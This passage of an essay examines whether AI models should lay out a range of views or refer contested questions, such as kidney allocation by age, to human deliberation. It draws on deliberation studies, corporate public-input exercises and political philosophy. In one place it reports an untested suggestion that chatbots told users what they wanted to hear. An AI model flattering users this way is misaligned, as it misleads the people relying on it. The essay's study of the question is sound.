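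But the conversations did not bring people closer together. The deliberative polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After conversations with the models, the gap was about the same as before (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A planned analysis measured the overall spread of opinion by its standard deviation, which fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the conversations. The rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the evidence that models failed to reduce disagreement is better than the evidence that they increased it.

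Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. Participants in a deliberative poll meet people from the other party and spend far longer than ten minutes on the subject, which may matter too.

The choice of model made little difference to how opinions changed, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities they were asked about. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different effects.

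This study is only indirect evidence on whether an AI should lay out a range of views or refer the question to human deliberation. The models' only standing instruction for the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. A suggested opening message asked the model to be a discussion partner, but no instruction required it to lay out the main reasonable views. One model might have done so anyway while another mostly asked questions. A direct test would give some people a range of views, have others deliberate on the same questions, and compare the two groups.

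The benchmark also treats the direction deliberation moved people as good. That is reasonable when deliberation corrects a factual mistake, but on a contested question there is no independent way to check whether people's later opinions are better than their earlier ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model could sometimes influence people for the better while moving them in the opposite direction from a poll.

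### Questions about AI that companies have put to the public

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and an exercise by Anthropic as promising initial steps. The exercises by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI differed a good deal in how much deliberation they involved.

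Meta's 2023 forum involved the most people, and they strongly favoured openness about data. After deliberation, between 78 and 88 per cent in each country supported letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history. Only 25 to 38 per cent supported it if users didn't know.

The forum's effects are harder to identify. Meta says its forums "inform" its products and policies, and its overview of them gives one example of a new feature, a speech-detection tool for virtual worlds called mute assist, which came from an earlier forum on the Metaverse. In November 2025 Meta joined five other companies in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were wary of agents in high-risk medical and financial tasks but more open to them if users had to give final approval. Meta's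 *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these views but names no product change that followed. In each case, the companies decided what to do with the results.

Anthropic's exercise led directly to an experimental model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to help write one. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they had no briefing, small-group discussion or expert panel.

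The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. An algorithm then sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with $s$. The score is the product of these probabilities. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the figures are 98 and 50 per cent, the score is 0.49, even if the first group is so large that most people overall agree.

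The cut-off was 0.723, so the first of these statements would only just have missed it. The researchers arrived at that number by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than by applying a theory of how much agreement is enough. They matched the constitution's count partly to reduce the risk of training problems.

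They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and maths. In one example, the public model explained why the evidence shows that the moon landing was real, while the other refused to answer. The public supplied most of the content of its constitution, but the researchers had the final say over the text because they chose the example statements, removed submissions, set the cut-off and reworded the winning statements as instructions.

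OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise closer to a survey, involving about 1,000 people living in 19 countries who could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

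The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks, because some of the agreement may reflect the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the document.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed edits. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It says that participants judged responses without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate.

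Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for points of agreement in their exercises. Anthropic used a consensus score to remove statements that divided the two groups, and OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. This is a sensible way to find rules that most people can accept, but it avoids contested questions. Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict, as when an honest answer is unkind, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

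### Groups that stay divided

It is easy to assume that referral yields one answer. Meta's forum shows why it may not. One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. These are the US participants' answers:

| When the chatbot should say that it is a bot | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| In every response | 33.6% | 19% |
| Periodically | 27.2% | 37% |
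| Once, when the user registers | 30.4% | 39% |
| Never | 5.5% | 3% |
| Don't know | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Deliberation moved the leading option here to third place. But no option had a majority before or after, and none had one in the other three countries either. To get a single decision from these answers, someone has to apply a *closing rule*, a rule for turning a group's opinions into its verdict.

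Different rules would give different verdicts. If the option with the most support wins, the chatbot identifies itself once, at registration, although a lead of two percentage points among 393 people could easily be chance. If the winner needs a majority, no option wins. A run-off between the top two options might well choose periodic reminders. They would win by about 56 per cent to 42 if people who wanted a reminder in every response preferred periodic reminders to a single one, and people who wanted none preferred the single one. Participants didn't rank the options, so these second choices are a plausible guess.

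Rating each proposal separately creates another difficulty, because a group can approve two that conflict. After deliberation, 65.0 per cent of Brazilian participants favoured letting chatbots use data such as a person's online activity to personalise their interactions, and 61.2 per cent favoured prioritising standardised responses that don't rely on such data. At least 26 per cent must have favoured both. They may have wanted each in different circumstances, but a company choosing a default setting would still not know which to use.

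Deliberation can also move different groups' views in different directions. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7 to 53.7 per cent in Spain, while opposition rose from 37.0 to 45.4 per cent in Germany. Meta could give the two countries different chatbots, but a transplant network that shares kidneys between two regions couldn't easily give them incompatible waiting lists.

Juries and committees face the same problem on a smaller scale. They can keep talking until everyone accepts a text, but that may produce vague wording or give one stubborn member a veto. They can take a majority vote, which always settles a yes-or-no question if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains. Or they can require a larger majority and report a split if they fall short. A split would give the transplant programme a range of answers again. The programme would know more about how much support each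 answer had among people who had thought about it, but it still couldn't rank its patients.

The programme should therefore choose the closing rule before it sees any votes, because whoever picks the rule afterwards can pick the result. A ranked ballot would also help, because it records people's second choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly fair. Group-aware consensus lets either large opinion group block a statement, which a simple majority vote doesn't, but it gives little protection to a small minority scattered across both groups. No closing rule removes this problem entirely, though a programme can protect some interests by not letting a vote override them.

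### Framing by the organisers

Organisers choose the question, the options and the briefing, and each choice can favour an outcome. The Brussels residents began with a scenario in which an AI system shares out electricity, and they could say which principles should guide it and which limits it must not cross. A resident who thought that no machine should have this job would have had to challenge the premise. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped design the jury, conclude that its format narrowed the problem and discouraged some other ways of thinking about it. They warn that such a process can end up affirming the technology it is supposed to examine.

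After Meta's forum, the share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact had risen in all four countries, and in Spain it rose from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent. Meta has an interest in how people see its products, so this could mean that the briefing was too favourable. It could also mean that people became less worried as they learned more. Other results count against the idea that the event was simply promotion. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in both Spain and the United States, and support for using people's past conversations without their knowledge fell in all four countries.

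Organisers don't seem able to remove their influence completely. When Huang and colleagues ran trials without example statements, participants were often confused and suggested principles outside the exercise's scope. They therefore supplied 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They also discarded the suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. That judgment made sense for a simple chatbot but would be harder to defend for an agent that can send emails.

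Organisers can at least make their influence smaller and easier to see. Polis lets participants submit their own ideas, unlike a deliberative poll, where the proposals are fixed. Outside groups can also check the briefing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the materials for the 2025 forum on AI agents. Reviewers will notice a slanted paragraph more easily than a missing option. For the donor question, it would be better to ask critics of the transplant programme to help write the options, and to give two randomly chosen panels differently worded briefings. If the panels reached very different conclusions, the programme would know that the wording had strongly influenced them.

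### Group polarisation

Another objection is that discussion can make like-minded people more extreme, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. They tend to hear more arguments for their own side, and some may exaggerate their views to fit in. A committee of surgeons who all mildly favour younger patients could end up strongly favouring them without learning anything new.

Deliberative polls guard against this by mixing people with different views, supplying arguments for both sides, and recording opinions in individual surveys instead of by a show of hands. These measures often appear to work. The spread of opinion and the partisan gap both narrowed in the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used. In Meta's forum, opinions generally converged between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't.

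That evidence comes mostly from questions of policy detail, such as tax rates, energy sources and chatbot settings. Hewitt and colleagues note that the depolarising effect applies to complex policy matters but not to issues that mainly symbolise people's identity. How much age should count in allocating kidneys looks more like a policy matter. Abortion and assisted dying may be closer to identity issues, so deliberation's success with energy policy is weak evidence that it would work for them.

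The defences are also weaker in other forms of referral. A jury has to agree on a text, so its members face more pressure to conform than people filling in a survey. An ethics committee whose members share a profession may begin with too little disagreement. A hospital could reduce the risk by appointing members from outside medicine and having everyone write down a view before discussion. The committee could then use these written views, much like a first poll, to see whether its members had changed their minds and in which direction.

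## When one decision has to be made for everyone

The student can disagree with her classmate about donor kidneys, so a jury or committee wouldn't be much use to her. But the transplant programme needs one answer, and so does a court, a school or an online platform when it has to act on a question that divides the people it serves.

### Three tests for a single decision

A question calls for a single decision if its outcome affects people who disagree about it and at least one of the following is true:

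- *The good cannot be divided.* Half a kidney is no use to either patient.
- *The rule must be common to all.* A waiting list can't rank each patient by the principle she prefers, because most patients could find one that puts them near the top.
- *The possible actions exclude one another.* A platform that removes a post can't also leave it up for the people who wanted to read it.

The kidney list passes all three tests, but passing one is enough to require a single decision for everyone. A speed limit, for example, has to be the same for all drivers even though nothing scarce is being handed out.

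Some questions seem to need a single decision only because someone has left out options. A town choosing between a library and a park may have the money for a small version of each. A platform may be able to put a warning label on a post or hide it from children. Options can also appear at a larger scale. Nobody can divide one kidney, but a health service can allocate part of a year's supply on one principle and part on another, as the United States eventually did.

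Many private choices don't meet the requirement that the outcome affect people who disagree. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs also has mutually exclusive options, but strangers who would choose differently don't have to live with the result.

### From a set of views to an action

Suppose that one kidney suits two patients equally well. One is 25 and has waited a year, and the other is 68 and has waited six. The four answers that the window for the donor question might hold lead to these choices:

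| Answer to the donor question | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|
| The young come first because they have lived less | The 25-year-old |
| The young come first only where they would gain more years | The 25-year-old, if she would gain more |
| Age should not count | The 68-year-old, who has waited longer |
| Children come first, but age makes no difference among adults | The 68-year-old, who has waited longer |

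A reply that lists all four answers doesn't settle who gets the kidney. Someone has to add a *decision rule*. Counting the views gives a tie here, and it is a poor rule anyway because the result depends on how the list is written. The last two answers agree about adults, so merging them would give the 25-year-old a win by two to one without anyone having changed their mind. Weighting each view by its support avoids this problem but needs a good survey and favours the majority. The programme could also draw lots, or use waiting time whenever the views conflict. People can reasonably object to any of these rules, so the choice among them is contested as well.

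Sometimes the views lead to the same decision in a particular case. If the 25-year-old had also waited longer, she would get the kidney under all four answers, and the programme could act without resolving the general question. A model that lists views for someone who has to act should therefore include what each view implies for the decision.

Software can carry out a decision rule, but someone still has to choose the rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. Members of a group write down their opinions, and one language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises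 it.

In experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than those of human mediators. But which statement wins depends partly on the voting method, and developers can choose a method that gives minorities more weight. An explicit rule is useful because people can inspect and debate it. Still, a statement that everyone in the group can endorse may be too general to decide the order of a waiting list.

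### Mill and Waldron

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. In chapter 4, he says that people should be free to make choices that don't harm others and "stand the consequences", though others may try to persuade them. Giving a range of answers suits these choices because it informs the person and leaves the decision to her. Mill's principle also allows a model to recommend one option, because a recommendation is persuasion, not force.

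The usual objection to Mill is that hardly any choice affects only the person who makes it. A father who refuses an operation may leave young children behind. Mill replied that society may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to another person, but not merely because others are upset or worse off in some remote way. This distinction helps, but people who disagree about a question often also disagree about what counts as harm.

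The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says the "circumstances of politics" exist when people feel the need for a common decision or course of action but disagree about what it should be. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (2020) argues that the need for collective action is the more fundamental of these two parts. The donor question supports this, because the student and the transplant programme face the same disagreement but only the programme has to find a common answer.

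The weak point of Waldron's two conditions is that they rely on a *felt* need for a common rule. Some people feel that a matter requires one while others feel that it's nobody else's business, and the conditions don't determine who is right. Mill's principle can help, since a risk of harm to others is a good reason to treat a matter as common. Neither idea settles who has the right to make the common decision.

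### Four hard cases

A patient choosing her own treatment is the easiest case. On Mill's view the choice is hers, and others with her illness can choose differently. A model can set out what surgery and drugs each offer to people with different priorities. But her choice depends on what the hospital makes available. If the surgery requires a bed in a crowded intensive care unit, someone has to make one decision for all the patients about who gets a bed.

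Now suppose the patient is unconscious and her son has to choose. Mill's argument for liberty doesn't give him the same freedom, because his own life isn't at stake. The same rule doesn't have to apply to every unconscious patient, but her treatment has to continue or stop, and the whole family will live with the result. The son probably needs a different range of views from the one a model would give a student writing about end-of-life care. His reply should focus on what his mother would have wanted, covering the plausible interpretations of what she said and how she lived. Public opinion matters much less. If his sister interprets the same evidence differently, a list of interpretations won't settle their disagreement, but the hospital's ethics committee might help.

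A parent's decision about vaccination combines several questions. Whether a vaccine works is a factual matter, and a model that presented it as a clash of views would mislead the parent. Whether to vaccinate the child is a choice made for someone else, and Mill's principle doesn't protect it as it protects choices about oneself. If the disease is infectious, the choice can also harm other children. A school that asks whether to admit unvaccinated pupils therefore needs a common rule, which a range of views can't provide. When a parent asks what to do, a model can give her the evidence and the considerations, and she can then make whatever choice the law leaves to her.

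An AI agent that moderates a platform has the least room to lay out a range of views, because it must either remove a post or leave it up, and the post stays up while it waits. Describing the arguments on each side would help the people who write the platform's policy, but someone needs to have turned those arguments into a rule before the agent reviews a post. No board could rule on every disputed post in time. The agent can still refer the cases it is least sure about to human reviewers, and a warning label may sometimes be better than removing a post or leaving it up unlabeled.

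### How the United States changed its kidney rule

The donor question has a history in the United States, where the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a body chartered by the government, writes the rules for allocating organs from people who have died. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains that the original system gave priority to patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, close matching mattered less and OPTN reduced its weight, and waiting time gradually became the main factor.

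A queue for kidneys can be less fair than it looks, because some patients can't survive a long wait. It also gave many long-lasting kidneys to people with few years left, and many short-lasting ones to young people, who then came back for another transplant. By July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list.

OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003 and in 2004 asked for a study of rules based on survival. The leading idea was to rank patients by *life years from transplant* (LYFT), an estimate of how much longer each would live with the kidney than without it. This is close to the view that the young should come first only when they would gain more years.

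Older patients objected that they would lose out under LYFT. Marginal Revolution's *Optimizing Kidney Allocation* (2010), a blog post, defended it by arguing that nearly everyone would pick the rule that produces the most years of life if they had to choose without knowing their age or when they might need a kidney. The post concluded that older patients' objections should count for less, because they would have favoured the rule when they were young.

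The argument has some force against a patient who supports each rule only while it benefits her. But the conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, because a cautious person might accept fewer years on average in return for a better chance of a kidney whenever she falls ill. The argument also doesn't account for the change from one rule to another. Someone who was 65 when LYFT began would have been young under a queue, so LYFT would put her at a disadvantage without ever having benefited her.

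Practical and legal objections did more to shape the outcome. OPTN's kidney committee, which led the work, considered three main alternatives:

- *Ranking everyone by LYFT.* A patient's place could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and transplant centres said they couldn't keep everyone on their lists medically ready.
- *Age matching.* Candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would have come first. In 2011 the committee received a warning that this might break the Age Discrimination Act, and it dropped the idea.
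- *Matching within quality bands.* The committee would have sorted both patients and kidneys into five groups, but waiting times would have differed too much between the groups.

The committee ran more than 50 simulations along the way. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, a presentation to the board by the committee's chair, compares five of the rules:

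| Rule | Years of life gained from each year's transplants | Kidneys going to people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching with longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (the rule OPTN adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

These figures were forecasts, but they show how much of a contested question evidence can settle. Age matching alone does slightly worse on both measures than age matching combined with longevity matching, so someone who cares only about these two measures can rule it out. Each of the other four rules either gains years of life and reduces older patients' access, or does the reverse. No simulation could determine how many years of life would justify a given loss of access.

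According to the forecasts, moving from the adopted rule to the combined one would have gained about 1,100 years of life for each percentage point taken from older recipients. The next step, to LYFT, would have gained about 620 per point, and adding national sharing about 430. The committee therefore turned down the step that gained the most years per point. Its main reason was probably legal, since the combined rule included age matching.

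The committee members said that changing the rule without adding donors only moves kidneys from some patients to others. In *The Kidney Allocation System*, Friedewald, Samana and colleagues (2013) describe the loss of years of life as perhaps the new system's biggest compromise, made to preserve access for patients of all ages.

### The rule that OPTN adopted

Longevity matching gives the fifth of adult candidates with the longest predicted survival priority for the best fifth of kidneys. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives the formula for predicting survival. For a candidate who has no diabetes and has never had a transplant, it reduces to

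$$s = 0.047 \max(A - 25,\ 0) + 0.315 \log(D + 1) + 0.130 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{D = 0\}$$

where $A$ is the candidate's age, $D$ is the number of years she has spent on dialysis, and the last term adds 0.130 if she hasn't started dialysis. A lower score means longer predicted survival. Among people not yet on dialysis, a 25-year-old scores 0.13, a 50-year-old 1.31 and a 68-year-old 2.15. The 50-year-old would just have made the top fifth in 2012. Age is not the only factor, because the full formula gives a 40-year-old with diabetes 1.52, a worse score than the healthy 50-year-old's.

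Age still has a large effect. According to Friedewald's figures, 96.7 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, compared with 10.1 per cent of those aged 46 to 55 and almost nobody older.

For the other four-fifths of kidneys, predicted survival doesn't count, and waiting time remains the main factor. Children have priority for roughly the best third of kidneys. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra points, and waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis even if a patient joined the list later. The system combines several answers to the donor question. This compromise was possible because OPTN was dividing thousands of kidneys that differ in quality, rather than allocating a single kidney.

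*Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) explains why officials treated using age in a formula differently from age matching, which was banned. Federal rules allow a programme to use age as a reasonable approximation of something it needs to know and can't practically measure. A government official advised the committee that age was a suitable stand-in for conditions such as heart disease, which weren't in the committee's data. Eidelson finds it plausible, though not certain, that the new system was legal.

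He also argues that the legal test, which concerns how well age predicts survival, leaves out much of what troubled people. Critics may accept the prediction and still feel that the rule treats older people as worth less. A legal test can therefore narrow a public debate before people have discussed what they disagree about most.

### What the consultation changed

OPTN held public hearings, followed by a forum in Dallas in 2007. OPTN (2008) asked for written responses, and a second forum took place in St Louis in 2009. The committee published a concept paper in 2011 and a full proposal in September 2012. Hundreds of people took part over nine years, including patients, donors' families and transplant professionals.

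The process combined expert review with public consultation, but did not include a random sample of citizens. The St Louis forum, for example, included representatives of patient groups and medical societies. These people know the subject and have a lot at stake, but they may not share the priorities of the wider public, whose members donate the kidneys.

Feedback in the early rounds changed the plan substantially, helping to end both LYFT and age matching. The last round changed mostly details. The committee kept the survival score as it was after sixteen comments about it, including about its use of age and its accuracy. It also kept the credit for earlier time on dialysis despite eight objections, because removing or capping the credit would have disproportionately harmed patients from ethnic minorities. It did relax a blood-test requirement and limit a special consent form to the lowest-quality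 kidneys. People probably have a better chance of influencing a rule's main principle if they comment before the final draft.

The board approved the system in mid-2013. *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* gives 4 December 2014 as the date it took effect, about eleven years after the review began. Tessler and colleagues say that the process took 20 years and that the old rule already considered expected years of life, but OPTN's record contradicts both claims.

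The decision gave transplant centres a list they could use, but it didn't end the disagreement. *Fixing a Mismatch* calls for giving older kidneys first to local patients of a similar age and for rethinking the survival score. OPTN has also worked on a further revision, known as continuous distribution, for which OPTN (2022) asked 431 people to weigh possible criteria against one another. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, told OPTN to pause the revision until it had corrected problems that a review had found, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

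The case suggests that a body that has to decide is helped more by a range of workable rules than by a range of moral views. The committee already knew the main moral positions, and it gained more from a comparison of how each rule would affect survival and older patients' access. An AI system could help to draft the rules and explain the forecasts, but someone would still have to choose one of the rules.

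### Decisions that belong to one person

Some single decisions don't need a collective body. A triage officer in an overwhelmed emergency department has minutes to decide who gets the last ventilator, and a judge has to decide whether a defendant goes home before trial. Both decisions bind people who may disagree with them, but they depend on details that an assembly couldn't learn in time, so they suit one accountable official.

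A single case often involves both kinds of decision. A hospital should decide in advance, for all patients, how much weight to give the chance of survival, since patients could fairly complain if that depended on who was on duty. The triage officer should judge how good a particular patient's chance is, because that depends on his condition at the time. If officials keep resolving the same value conflict differently, they have a reason to ask a collective body for a common rule.

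A model may be right to offer a range of views on the part of the decision that is left to the officer or judge. A judge who has noticed only the risk that a defendant will flee could learn from a model that his job and his children also bear on the decision. A recommendation might save her time, but she might then have to justify departing from it. A long list could be dangerous for the triage officer, who would need a few relevant considerations in an order agreed beforehand.

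*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the kind of AI people want for such decisions. The researchers asked 150 people in the United States to compare three imaginary, equally accurate systems. One couldn't explain how it reached its output, one explained reasoning that might feel foreign, and one reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A majority preferred the humanlike system in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation and bail.

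The survey respondents were members of the public, and few of them are likely to have set bail or allocated a ventilator. The results suggest that people want reasoning they can follow when the stakes are high, and laying out a range of views and the considerations behind them could supply some of that. But the results don't show that people would prefer a range, because every system in the survey gave a recommendation or made a decision.

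### A range followed by a verdict

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* is the closest test of whether a model can give both a range of views and a verdict. Each of its 50 clinical dilemmas offered two medically reasonable actions, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. Each action favoured some of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing him good, avoiding harm, and treating people justly. Doctors rejected 60 of 110 draft cases, partly to make sure that the remaining conflicts were realistic.

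The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times and to 25 doctors once. The models' average coverage was 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.90), but the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 82 per cent of cases. The doctors were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided doctors most.

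A second score measured how much of each explanation concerned the competing values, and it averaged 0.61. The paper suggests that models may write more about the values that favour their chosen option. That is plausible, but the score averages the two sides, so it can't show which one they wrote more about.

The consistency doesn't seem to come from the particular wording. When the researchers paraphrased the value-laden sentences in a case, fewer than 9 per cent of recommendations changed, compared with 3 per cent when they repeated the original. When they reversed the values at stake, 23 per cent changed. They also removed the instruction to choose, and about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one of the two options. This result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt still told the model it was a doctor giving medical advice, and the case still presented two recommendations.

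Faulting the models just for repeating themselves would be unfair, because each doctor answered only once and the study can't show whether a doctor would change her mind if asked ten times. A single model resembles a single doctor with settled opinions, and most of the models' priorities fell within the doctors' range. Four models gave much less weight to the patient's wishes, between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the doctors as a group. The doctors were volunteers, mainly from American academic hospitals, so other doctors might have set a different standard.

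Patients who consult the same model will mostly get the same recommendation, while those who consult 25 doctors will meet different priorities and can seek a second opinion. This uniformity is a defect when a patient is choosing her own treatment, because her priorities should guide the decision and the model's recommendation may reflect different ones. The programme does need uniformity for a waiting list, but the model would be applying a rule that nobody had adopted.

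Discussing both sides doesn't remove this uniformity. It may still give a doctor reasoning to challenge, but the study didn't measure whether readers challenged the explanations or just followed the recommendation.

Using several models would bring in more perspectives, since the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did. But according to the paper, someone would have to choose the models, decide whether to weight their votes, and reconcile their answers, so the hospital would again need a decision rule. A simpler option is for one model to tell the psychiatrist that discharge is better if the patient's wishes come first, and that a hold is better if preventing harm does. She could then apply the priorities that the law and the hospital had set, and take responsibility for the rest of the judgment.

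## Who has the right to settle the question

The hospital can set priorities for the psychiatrist because the law makes it responsible for how its staff treat patients. The company behind the model she consulted has no such role. The model may reason well about detention and consent, but that doesn't explain why its view should prevail over the psychiatrist's, the hospital's or the patient's.

The company lacks *legitimacy*, the property that gives a decision a claim on people who disagree with it. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) divides this idea in two. It defines *authority* as the moral power to create duties by giving commands, and uses "legitimacy" more narrowly for the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. Both differ from power, since a platform can delete a post whether or not it has the right to.

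### The argument for a range

The case for giving a range of answers has four premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about the question.
2. Imposing an answer on people who reasonably reject it requires authority.
3. An AI developer lacks that authority.
4. A range of answers imposes nothing.

The conclusion is that a developer should have its model present a range of views instead of endorsing one. The first premise is true of contested questions by definition, and the second is a widely shared view about coercion, but the other two need more defence.

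Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not give someone authority over them. He calls the opposite inference the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose that one religion is true. If knowledge gave authority, its believers would have the right to rule everyone who sincerely doubts it. Most people reject that conclusion, including many who think that their own religion is the true one. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim authority just because its model answered moral questions better than any philosopher.

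Consent is a better source of authority. Estlund says that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's agreement, however skilled the doctor is. Someone who asks a model for its recommendation has agreed to hear one. But the other patients on a waiting list haven't agreed to anything, and a user can't consent for them by accepting the terms of service. Estlund also rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits, because nobody can consent without realising it. By the same reasoning, people who use a chatbot don't thereby consent to its maker's views on whether age should affect who gets a kidney.

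So the premise about the developer's authority looks sound, but the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a single answer imposes something. If a model tells the student that age shouldn't count, she is free to disagree, and Mill would call the reply persuasion. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) makes the related argument that equality and authorisation matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for the conversational norms of chatbots.

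The argument is therefore a weak defence of giving the student a range. Better reasons are probably that a range helps her think, and that one company shouldn't push a very large number of people in the same direction. The argument is stronger when the transplant programme copies a model's answer into its rules, because patients are then subject to it. But someone would still have to impose a ranking, and the argument doesn't establish who that should be.

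### What a range imposes

The premise that a range imposes nothing is not literally true, because someone chooses which views to include, which comes first and how much space each one gets. A reply to the donor question could open with the view that the young have lived less, illustrate it with a 25-year-old who has small children, and mention waiting time only in the final line. It would include all the main answers, but a reader might still come away favouring the young.

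Newspaper editors make the same choices, but readers can find another newspaper whose editor chose differently. Lazar and Manuali raise this problem for models that summarise public consultations. They argue that the biases of human summarisers tend to cancel out over many cases, while a model can repeat one bias everywhere, and nobody can hold it accountable. They also cite evidence that models capture the most frequent points in a set of texts and miss rare but important ones, such as a minority's warning that a policy would seriously harm them.

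It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a range of views imposes less than a verdict does. The student can ask what the reply left out or put the same question to another company's model, but a patient who loses her place in the queue can't get it back by asking again. A developer therefore needs less justification for a range than for a verdict, though it still owes users an explanation of how it selects the views.

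### Who draws the Overton window

To give that account, a developer needs a test for which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or substantial public support. Estlund's test has a different purpose. He calls a point of view *qualified* if objections from it can defeat a justification for political power. He leaves the full list of exclusions open, but he excludes the crazy, the vicious, and people who believe that their race has a right to rule others.

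Each test can admit a view that the other excludes. A belief in racial rule would enter the window if enough people held it and the developer added no further restriction, while Estlund would give it no weight however popular it was. Conversely, a religious community that makes up one per cent of the population might reject the medical definition of death used in organ donation. A 5 per cent threshold would exclude its view, but Estlund could still count it as qualified, because a qualified view needn't be popular, or even true. He says that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

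Popularity seems a fair guide to which views to include for the student, who wants to know what positions she will meet. But the transplant programme has to justify its rule to everyone the rule binds, so popularity is a poor guide there. A range of views written for the programme should include objections from small groups that the rule would harm, even if very few people in a survey would raise them.

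Someone still has to apply the test. Estlund expects critics to call his exclusions elitist, and he replies that a fully inclusive test would let Nazis reject any justification they disliked. This reply works for extreme cases but helps little with borderline ones, such as the view that patients who caused their own illness should wait longer. Nobody is obviously the right judge of those cases. A developer has commercial interests, and a government might exclude its critics. Someone would also have to set the threshold for a survey or appoint the members of a panel.

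Who draws the window is therefore also contested, and that question can't be referred to a higher authority indefinitely. A developer can at least publish its test, say whose opinions it surveyed, and let outsiders report missing views. It could also refer the test to an assembly, whose ruling would apply to every contested question the model receives. These steps would make the choice easier to challenge, but not neutral.

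### The argument for referral

The case for referral has three premises:

1. A decision that binds people who disagree needs a procedure they can accept.
2. Fair deliberation is such a procedure.
3. Correctly predicting the result of deliberation is no substitute for holding it.

So if a fair deliberation could settle a binding question, an AI shouldn't settle it, whether with its own answer or with a forecast of what people would decide.

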